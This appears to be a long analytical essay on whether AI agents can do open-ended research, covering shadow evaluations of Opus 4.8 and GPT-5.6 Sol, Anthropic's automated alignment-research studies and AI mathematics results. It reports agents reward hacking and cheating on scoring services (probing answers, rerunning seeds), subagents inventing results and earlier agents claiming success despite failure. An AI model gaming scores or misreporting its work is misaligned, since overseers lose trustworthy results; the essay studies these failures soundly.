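The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments and obtained outside reviews through the web and email. Nine of the twelve coauthors who made predictions beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. The only technical fault a person had to fix was the one in OpenClaw.

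Writing up is also a tactical skill, and the agents did it badly. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit. The personality paper had no charts of its results in the main text and cited 16 works, whereas the original authors' paper had 15 visualisations and cited 52.

Opus 4.8 matched the best experts' final scores in TasteVal, so the difference is striking, although the standards also differed. TasteVal compared the model with experts working under the same limits, while Africa and his fellow reviewer compared its work with papers that took months. But TasteVal also gave the model a score to improve, while on these two questions it had to decide for itself what a good answer would look like.

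### One run from start to finish

The TabPFN run began well. The agent reviewed the literature and proposed ways to detect trouble from the model's internals, for instance by checking which labelled rows the model attended to. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who led the original project and reviewed the result, found these ideas similar to his own early ones.

The agent dropped its most ambitious target within ten hours. By hour 14 it had considered and rejected six approaches, using real tables but mostly artificial changes to the data. The scaffold's rules barred it from starting to write before hour 48 unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The agent committed to its main finding about 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

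The agent concluded that signals from inside TabPFN offer no advantage in detecting a harmful change. Nguyen called this "proof by example", since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail. But he added that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried really don't work. Better data therefore probably wouldn't have saved those ideas. The agent's larger mistake was to decide that the search was over when it still had more than 100 hours to look for another idea.

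The paper's other main finding was that no alarm can detect a change in the correct labels if the input data stay the same. This is almost true by definition, because the alarm monitors only the inputs.

The agent then did a lot of competent work to support its negative result. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory. It sent a draft to several AI reviewers and revised it ten times, and the verdict was "Weak Reject" each time. A test on a second model seemed to overturn the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. That check took good experimental judgement, but the agent used it to defend a conclusion not worth publishing.

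It did find an alarm that beat two published methods on artificial changes. But the alarm used nothing specific to TabPFN, and Nguyen recognised it as a version of existing work. On real changes, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

The agent declared the project finished at about hour 116, with three and a half hours left. It received the extension at hour 119 and submitted its final draft at about hour 142. Its own reviewer still gave a "Weak Reject", and the agent had left 59% of its budget for model use unspent. The two runs spent $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

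In the personality run, the agent stopped exploring early for the opposite reason. It had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but after five hours the first method showed some basic positive results, and the agent ignored the other two. Much later it compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent took a risk on something new only in the extra day, when it ran a nine-hour test that failed.

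### Good reviews and poor revisions

Each agent could call a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults the experts later found. It objected that testing "six hand-designed statistics" did not rule out an advantage, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. It also criticised the agent for picking the personality traits by hand.

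The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the paper could pass as honest. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A narrower claim answers the objection that the evidence is too weak, but it gives the reader less reason to care about the result. Neither agent went back to look for a better approach after a string of rejections.

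Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble prioritizing. The agents gave similar weight to the fatal problems and the many small ones mentioned in the reviews. Both agents also relied too much on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of their outside tools, which had recommended acceptance for early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own.

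These two runs don't show that the subagent's reviews can separate good papers from bad ones, which they would need to do to be useful as a training reward. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. The subagent's written criticisms are more encouraging because they matched the experts', though some, such as the complaint about hand-picked examples, might also fit good papers. Having the subagent review the original authors' papers would help to settle this. The subagent was also too generous, giving a "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

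### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex. The time and money budgets were the same. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work with the review.

This agent kept exploring for longer, but used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It worked on different hypotheses for most of that time, and began testing a candidate at scale only after spending most of the budget. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper, which had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

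Kirgis and colleagues judge that the agent again made no novel contribution and ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding and using a dataset that contained a real change. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result plainly.

The repeat makes it less likely that one company's model or one scaffold caused the failure. But it used a question that an agent had already failed on, so it adds no evidence about how agents would do on other questions. The team also judged the repeat themselves, whereas the two scores from original authors are for the Opus 4.8 runs.

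### How much weight the result can bear

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. An agent that succeeds on such questions half the time would still fail on both in one case out of four, and the chance of two failures drops below 5% only if the success rate is above about 78%. The coauthors' median forecast had been a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, which is consistent with two failures. The logs are better evidence than the count, because in them agents make similar mistakes on unrelated questions.

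The study also didn't test human researchers under the same limits. An expert with six days and no previous work on the problem might not have produced a NeurIPS paper either. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewers criticized the choice of experiments and the reasoning, not the number of experiments, and that the Opus agents left much of their budget unused. This is a good answer as far as those complaints go, but it doesn't show how far the agents are behind people, since researchers in a hurry also run weak experiments and stop too early.

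Both reviewers are coauthors of the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Africa added a private comment to his review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". However, the AI reviewers, who saw only the finished papers, rejected most drafts for similar reasons. The team has published the reviews and invites other experts to read the agents' work. For now they can read only the personality paper, because the original TabPFN study is not public and the team is withholding the agent's version.

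Several critics blame the scaffold. Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, told *Nature* that a more restrictive scaffold could easily fix some of the problems, according to Huxiu. A reader commenting on the team's own summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* in AI as Normal Technology, argued that the study measured the scaffold as much as the model, because keeping to a long-term goal, budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough depend on the whole system. The team replied that it agrees models should be judged together with their scaffolds, and pointed to the repeat in Codex.

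A conflict between OpenClaw and the way Anthropic signs its models' reasoning crashed the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two papers were about equally poor. That is not a strong argument, since the run with more crashes got the lower score. The crashes may well have made the agents forget instructions, but they are less likely to explain the decision to stop looking for ideas, because the agent in Codex, which did not have this fault, also failed to find a good one.

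Lu's remedy would probably help in practice. A scaffold could forbid an agent from writing before hour 48, or force it to restart after three rejections. But those rules would reflect the judgement of the people who wrote them. This hardly matters to a laboratory that wants good papers, but it means that better papers would not show that models are acquiring judgement. After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

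The agents also had to submit a paper and had no way to report that they had failed to answer the question. This may explain why the TabPFN agent turned its failures into a paper about a negative result. It doesn't explain as well why the agent settled on that paper so early, when it could have kept looking for a positive result and written up the negative one at the end if it found none.

The team's opinions could also have influenced the study. Some core members are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to start improving themselves rapidly in the near future. They disclose this and say there is no unbiased way to run such an evaluation. To limit the effect, they made pilot runs to improve the scaffold, added instructions against the failures they saw there, and recruited coauthors with different views. They also want critics to join the core team for later rounds. Publishing the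 coauthors' predictions was useful because it shows where the results surprised people, and the engineering went better than most had expected.

Finally, the study did not test the strongest models. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not use it as the researcher. Those limits may also have affected Fable 5's work on the scaffold. Opus 4.8 already had a stronger successor, Opus 5, when the paper came out, so the scores describe what agents could do in mid-2026.

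### Creativity, reasoning or fixation

The coauthors agree on what the agents did but not on why. Some think the agents lacked creativity, because they had no new ideas once the first ones failed. Others blame poor reasoning, such as inferring a general impossibility from a few failed signals. Another explanation is "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent settles on a conclusion and then interprets all later evidence to fit it. The paper also mentions functional fixedness, a term from psychology for failing to see that a familiar tool has other uses.

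These explanations call for different remedies. A fresh copy of the model, without the failed attempts in its context, should do better if the problem is lock-in, but will also run out of ideas if the model lacks them. The agents could launch subagents with an empty context, but they rarely used them to start over.

The self-reviews suggest that poor reasoning is not the whole explanation. A copy of the model that saw only the paper noticed the leap in the argument, so the model could reason well enough to spot it. This is consistent with lock-in, but an agent that understood the criticism and had no better idea would have behaved the same way.

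The GPT-5.6 Sol run points more towards a shortage of ideas, because the agent spent most of its time on different hypotheses and still produced nothing new. Both reviewers did find the Opus agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting. But those hypotheses resembled the experts' own first attempts, so the agents may have proposed what most specialists would try and then had nothing to add. At that stage, the project needed a different kind of creativity, such as a new way to frame the question or a stronger test of an idea that had just failed.

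Kirgis and colleagues connect this with other cases in which models don't stop to reassess what they are doing, including Epoch's board-game test. According to Huxiu, Kapoor thinks the agents lacked originality overall, while several coauthors disagree and are more optimistic about the technology. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, another of the study's leaders, is "very open" to the possibility that limits on judgement and creativity will shift quickly.

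### What stopped earlier agents

Earlier agents often failed before their judgement became the main problem. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent papers and gave agents the data, the existing methods and the test code, but withheld each paper's new method. The agents had to invent their own methods and beat the existing ones. An agent based on GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs, and on average it completed about a quarter of each problem's smaller tasks.

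ResearchGym is closer to TasteVal than to a shadow evaluation because a program scores the results. It shows that a score does not make research easy for a model that can't reliably finish the work. Because so many tasks were incomplete, the 1 in 15 figure is weak evidence about how good GPT-5's ideas were.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with a chain of six agents, each handling one stage of research. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. The reasons for the three failures are stronger evidence than one acceptance at such a venue.

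The table sorts the problems from all three studies by the kind of skill involved. Some could go in either column. For example, an agent may ignore its deadline because it has lost track of the instruction or because it misjudges how much it could still do.

| Study | Tactical failures | Failures of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | Difficulty coordinating parallel experiments; running out of context | Impatience; poor use of time and resources; too much confidence in weak hypotheses |
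| Trehan and Chopra | Falling back on habits from training data; code that drifts from the plan; lost memory over long tasks | Declaring success despite obvious failure; weak experimental design; too little understanding of the field |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Unclear writing; wrong length and format; forgotten instructions | Rejecting ideas on weak evidence; settling too early; narrowing claims when criticised; misusing the budget |

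Tactical failures became much less serious between these studies. GPT-5 often could not finish its tasks, and three of Trehan and Chopra's four projects failed. Opus 4.8 completed both of its projects, with faults mainly in the presentation. But impatience and poor use of resources appear in both ResearchGym and the shadow evaluation. The studies used different problems and scaffolds, so this comparison can't show how fast either skill has improved.

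Agents seem to have improved in at least one part of judgement, accepting evidence against their claims. Trehan and Chopra's agents announced success when their experiments had plainly failed, but the Opus 4.8 agents abandoned attractive initial claims when the evidence went against them. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code for signs that the agents had misrepresented their results to make a better paper, and found none. Subagents did invent or distort results five times, and the main agent caught every case, though this was partly due to the scaffold, since the main agent had explicit instructions to check the subagents' work.

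### Newer tests of open-ended research

The team planned more shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 and a larger set of papers. No results from these seem to have appeared by late November 2026, so nobody yet knows whether the original authors would score newer models higher. Other groups have run related tests, but each changes an important part of the design.

*Into the Unknown* gives agents a direction chosen by the scientist who wrote the original paper. It therefore measures whether an agent can carry out an approach that a scientist would pursue, but not whether it can choose a direction, which is the decision the two Opus agents handled worst. A low score would be easier to attribute to poor execution, but a high score would be little evidence that the agent could have found the direction itself.

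*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own research questions and produced five papers, with written instructions but no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody has checked these ratings against human decisions, so the overall verdicts are uncertain. The questions still depended heavily on people's choices, since changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced.

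The largest experiment, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), involved 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories let the agents write studies, review each other's work and share a preprint server. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Overall, the agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. The two Opus 4.8 agents similarly checked their own results carefully but had little to offer once their first ideas had failed.

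## Whether search can replace judgement when results can be scored

The two Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluation tried a few ideas and then settled for what they had. If each trial took very little time and compute and returned a score, an agent would not need to choose so carefully, because it could try every idea it had and keep whatever worked. On this view, judgement mainly saves trials, so it matters less as trials take less time and compute. Wen, Qiu and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They write that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity".

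### How many trials good judgement saves

Suppose one idea in 50 succeeds. The chance that n independent trials include at least one success is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 87% for n = 100. A researcher with better judgement, whose ideas succeed one time in ten, gets the same chance from about 19 trials. At $10 a trial, the better judgement saves about $800, which is hardly worth anyone's attention. At $100,000 a trial it saves about $8 million. And if a laboratory can afford only five trials, its chance of a success is 10% with the ordinary ideas and 41% with the better ones.

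The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent, which they won't be if an agent keeps proposing variations on one idea. Suppose ideas come in families. In one family out of ten, each idea has a 20% chance of working, and in the other nine nothing works. One idea in 50 still works, but the chance of finding one now depends on how the agent spreads its 100 trials across the families.

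| How the agent spends 100 trials | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One trial in each of 100 families | 87% |
| Five trials in each of 20 families | 75% |
| Ten trials in each of 10 families | 61% |
| All 100 trials in one family | 10% |

Scores can also be wrong. Suppose a test detects 80% of the ideas that work but also passes 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 ordinary ideas, of which 2 work, it passes on average 1.6 that work and 4.9 that don't, so three quarters of the apparent successes are false. Testing more ideas doesn't lower that proportion, but choosing them with better judgement does. For the researcher whose ideas work one time in ten, only a little over a third are false. A second test on fresh data would remove most of the false successes, as long as it doesn't share the flaws of the first.

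### What agents have found with a fixed score

Karpathy's overnight run, an example of what he calls auto-research, is a simple case. He chose the problem, the metric and the limits. The Decoder reports that some of the agent's adjustments interact. Someone who changes one setting at a time will miss changes that help only when made together, and because 20 settings make 190 pairs, patience matters more here than insight. Karpathy concludes that researchers at the big laboratories trust their intuition too much. That may be true for the last adjustments to a program that already works, but his agent never had to decide whether the program was worth improving.

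Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presents a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a harder problem. They looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Safety researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The trained model's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

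The study's measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the strong model's score after training with the new method, "teacher" is the weak model's score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher score is 60, the student score is 75 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers were not inventing new methods and, at eight hours a day each, would have worked only about 112 hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test. But their best method also worked on mathematics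 and coding data after its settings were adjusted somewhat, so much of the gain was probably real. A second method worked on mathematics data but not on coding data.

The best evidence for the search argument is that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. If experts are often wrong about which directions will work, it makes sense to try them all when trials take few resources.

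The agents also engaged in reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label answers without the weak teacher. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which worked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring service by changing the prediction for one test item and watching whether the score rose or fell. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and patching them led to new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. A wide search finds flaws in the scoring as well as good methods, so someone has to judge whether the winning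 result came from a flaw or a good method.

People chose the problem, the score, the models and the data. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction, and this turned out to be important. Agents without assigned directions improved more slowly and ended lower. The team sorted every idea into one of eleven families and tracked the entropy, a measure of how evenly the agents were spread:

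H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.2 bits, and nine agents in the same family give zero. Without directions, the entropy soon collapsed as agents crowded into a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The argument that diversity can replace taste therefore needs a source of diversity, and in this study people supplied it.

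They didn't have to supply much, though, because a list of vague directions takes far less work than a research plan. When Claude wrote detailed ideas in advance, performance was much worse, partly because the ideas were too similar to one another and partly because many that sounded principled failed in practice. The agents did better when they could run a quick check first and then change course. They also had an advantage over evolutionary search, which alters ideas and keeps those with good scores. If a run fails because training became unstable, a search that uses only the score may drop the whole direction, while an agent can read the log, correct the settings and try again. These observations come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale. They suggest that efficient search needs experimental judgement and so can't fully replace it.

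The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their adaptation of the method was at fault, but the result is a reason not to assume that a method found on two small models will work elsewhere.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's August 2026 study covers more problems and has a larger human comparison. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The researchers chose the faults and picked three to five benchmarks for each. For every benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

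closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. The mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't get a high score by improving only one. Each method also had to pass a check for damage to the model's general abilities.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method got about half an hour of training on one GPU. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

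For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven faults, no human method both passed the abilities check and scored above zero.

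The comparison sets about 150 attempts with feedback against about four without, so it measures the value of search more than the quality of anyone's ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also note that taking the best of 150 noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above the average. With four benchmarks of 200 questions each and a baseline of 50%, that would be about nine points of the gap. Luck of that size can't explain the difference on deception, but feedback might explain much of it.

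Another experiment supports the view that search can replace a good starting choice. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The agents still relied on human judgement. Every run began with a review of the published research, and the agents followed it closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach. Removing the review from a run on sycophancy lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only one run of each kind. The agents had access to years of other people's decisions about what was worth trying, so one more researcher's idea added little. A fault that nobody had studied would be a harder test of whether search can replace judgement.

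The quality of the score also depended on the people who designed it. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Every method also passed the abilities check, even though the models' ability to follow instructions fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check allowed each drop because it was within the margin of error, but ten independent changes would all be negative by chance only about once in a thousand times. Although the runs aren't fully independent, because they share some target models, the drop is probably real, and ranking methods by score does nothing to prevent it.

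Agents cheated less than in the earlier study. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent reran the same model hoping for a better score by chance. None of the methods that the study reports as best came from cheating. The difference may be due to stricter monitoring, the newer model, or the fact that agents never saw the test questions.

Short trials made all of this possible. One machine can run 150 half-hour trials in about three days, but would need nearly three years to run 150 week-long ones. Chen and colleagues expect some of the most serious faults to appear only when models work on their own for days. Progress on those faults would be slower, and choosing the right experiment would matter more.

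### Whether breadth or better ideas matter more

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of breadth more directly. The researchers chose eight machine-learning problems, such as learning from few examples or protecting private data, decided how to score the results, and gave agents working code to start from. The AI Scientist tried many hypotheses in parallel, AIDE searched a tree of solutions, and Claude Code followed instructions to refine one line of work. The AI Scientist did best, and agents with more varied ideas improved their scores more.

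But these systems differ in much more than breadth. Claude Code often stopped before it had finished. An agent that stops early tries fewer ideas and gains less, so breadth and gains would be correlated even if breadth didn't help. The directed and undirected agents in the weak-to-strong study are a better comparison, because they differed only in whether people assigned them directions.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. The variety of their agents' ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while the scores kept rising, and results were no better for faults where the search was broader. The example with families of ideas suggests why the two Anthropic studies disagree. Breadth helps when nobody knows which family contains the good ideas, but once the literature has identified one, further trials are more useful inside it. The newer model in the August study may also have needed less help,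 and neither study separates these explanations.

The quality of individual ideas matters as well as their diversity. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used MLE-bench, a collection of data-science competitions with fixed scores. One model suggested ideas and another wrote the code. Reinforcement learning on ten tasks improved the first model's suggestions, and the pair then scored higher on 51 other tasks than it had before this training. Agents can evidently learn to suggest better ideas where a score exists, as the argument about reward signals predicts.

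### Mathematics and the limits of repeated trials

Agents can't find mathematical proofs by luck, even though computer checking seems to make mathematics ideal for search. The checker for Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. An argument with 50 steps and ten options at each step has 10⁵⁰ possible versions, so a model that finds the right one in a few hours must have a good sense of which lines of argument are promising. Success in mathematics is therefore evidence of creativity and of judgement within a problem.

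*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, has the best-controlled results. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

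One of the two concerns graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours to keep connected points different, even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if "very close" is defined strictly enough, three colours always suffice.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes many further attempts by Astra, often with larger budgets. Astra solved five problems in all, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts on those five and in none of 172 attempts on most of the others. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have been spread over about 13 problems. Instead they were concentrated in five, including one that Astra solved in all six attempts. Failed attempts on a problem are a sign that the next one will fail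 too, so the formula for independent trials greatly overestimates how much repetition helps here.

Repetition was also expensive. The five solutions cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 each in the fixed-budget run. Companies usually announce only what the successes cost. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that OpenAI said finding the ten solutions in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, would cost about $2,000 in tokens. Counting only successes, Astra's two solutions in the fixed-budget run cost $465, but the whole run cost about $20,000.

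A better model achieved more than repeated attempts had. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's next release. That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

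Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the claimed full solutions at 63% of the 372 in *On mass-produced math*, which would be about 6% of the problems attempted. This is not quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates.

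OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Two of the most celebrated results were exceptions to the standard procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*: a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry.

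### What mathematicians have verified, and whether the methods are new

Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, and by 10 October nobody had confirmed that these statements matched the original problems. A mismatch is less likely for the Erdős problems, because outsiders wrote the Lean versions in advance. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 papers are a small share of the 722, but they reflect only the errors that people found in the first few days.

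OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, includes a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper. For a later claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examines it.

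Verification of the Hodge result is still incomplete. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who says the result has simplified his work but doubts that anybody understands the proof. The same summary reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and that researchers have since verified it. A second-hand report is not enough to confirm a claim this large.

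Mathematicians disagree about how new the methods are. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects all 372 groups of results to contain "clever new ideas" that people will eventually put to use, though he wrote this a few days after the release, before anyone could have read most of them. One mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) said a person who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

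In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that have almost nothing in common. The technique replaces a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" although he already knew the central trick. In the classification that Jaffe and Sherburn used for TasteVal, this would count as Composed rather than Invented. Sauer also says that mathematicians repeatedly reuse a few tricks, so much of the human work that people admire could count as Composed too.

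Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and experts need time to tell such a change from a new idea. They think Astra's five solutions are correct but that mathematicians don't yet fully understand them. On a first look, its six solutions to the colouring problem contain three distinct arguments, and so do its four proofs of another conjecture. Finding several routes to a result nobody had proved takes more than recall. These results are good evidence of creativity, at least in the sense of new combinations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, likewise regards the year's mathematics as a large advance in what he had called the main missing ingredient. Experts will have to work through the proofs before there can be evidence that models invent new concepts.

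### Solving a problem and posing one

Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right lemma, or intermediate result, harder than proving it. He describes his research as looking for the simplest situation that mathematicians don't understand, and solving problems as secondary.

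Litt's remark about lemmas counts partly in the models' favour, because writing a long proof requires posing smaller problems along the way. Astra posed one in the colouring problem when, instead of trying to show directly that three colours are enough, it chose to prove a stronger claim that also controls where the third colour appears. It chose this claim because it can be carried from each stage of the argument to the next.

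But a lemma is good if it helps to prove the theorem, and the model can find that out within hours. There is no such test of whether a new research question was worth asking. Skill at posing lemmas may carry over to posing research problems, but the published results don't show whether it does, because people chose the problems. The 68 conjectures came from Erdős and other mathematicians, and Bloom selected them. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems for its model and then decided which results to publish.

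Search can still take over part of problem choice. A mathematician with a few years to spend on a problem has to guess which ones are within reach, but a company can give all 4,000 problems to a model and see which ones it solves. The model still relies on the people who posed the problems to have chosen ones worth solving. There are plenty of those for now, but if models keep solving them at this autumn's rate, good new questions will become scarcer and the ability to pose them will matter more.

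The mathematician Terence Tao sees signs that this is already happening. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its full potential. He worries that researchers will stop sharing promising directions. His concern makes sense only if those directions are still valuable to people with powerful models, which suggests that the models are not yet producing enough good ones.

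## Reading the evidence from inside AI laboratories

Agents inside AI companies work every day on problems that nobody has turned into a test. The companies have logs of what an agent suggested, where a researcher overruled it and how the work turned out. They also know how much computing each project used, and they know months before release how well their models perform. These records could show agents' judgement in ordinary use, which benchmarks can only imitate.

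Outsiders are finding it harder to gather such evidence themselves. METR has run experiments in which software developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. In February, METR (2026) explained that the sample has become skewed because developers now expect so much help from AI. The sample probably leaves out the most active AI users and the tasks on which people expect AI to help most, so METR thinks its estimate of AI's effect is probably too low.

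A company's own figures have different weaknesses. The company decides which ones to publish, outsiders can't check the raw data, and one of the company's own models often judges the results. The company also has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and rapid progress appeals to investors, but it can attract regulation and trigger the company's own safety commitments. To interpret a figure, a reader needs to know how the company selected the cases and, above all, which decisions people made before the AI started work.

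### Choosing the next step

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test that comes close to measuring judgement in real research. Anthropic collected sessions from January to March in which its researchers used Claude Code, its coding agent, to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. It then gave several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

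Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

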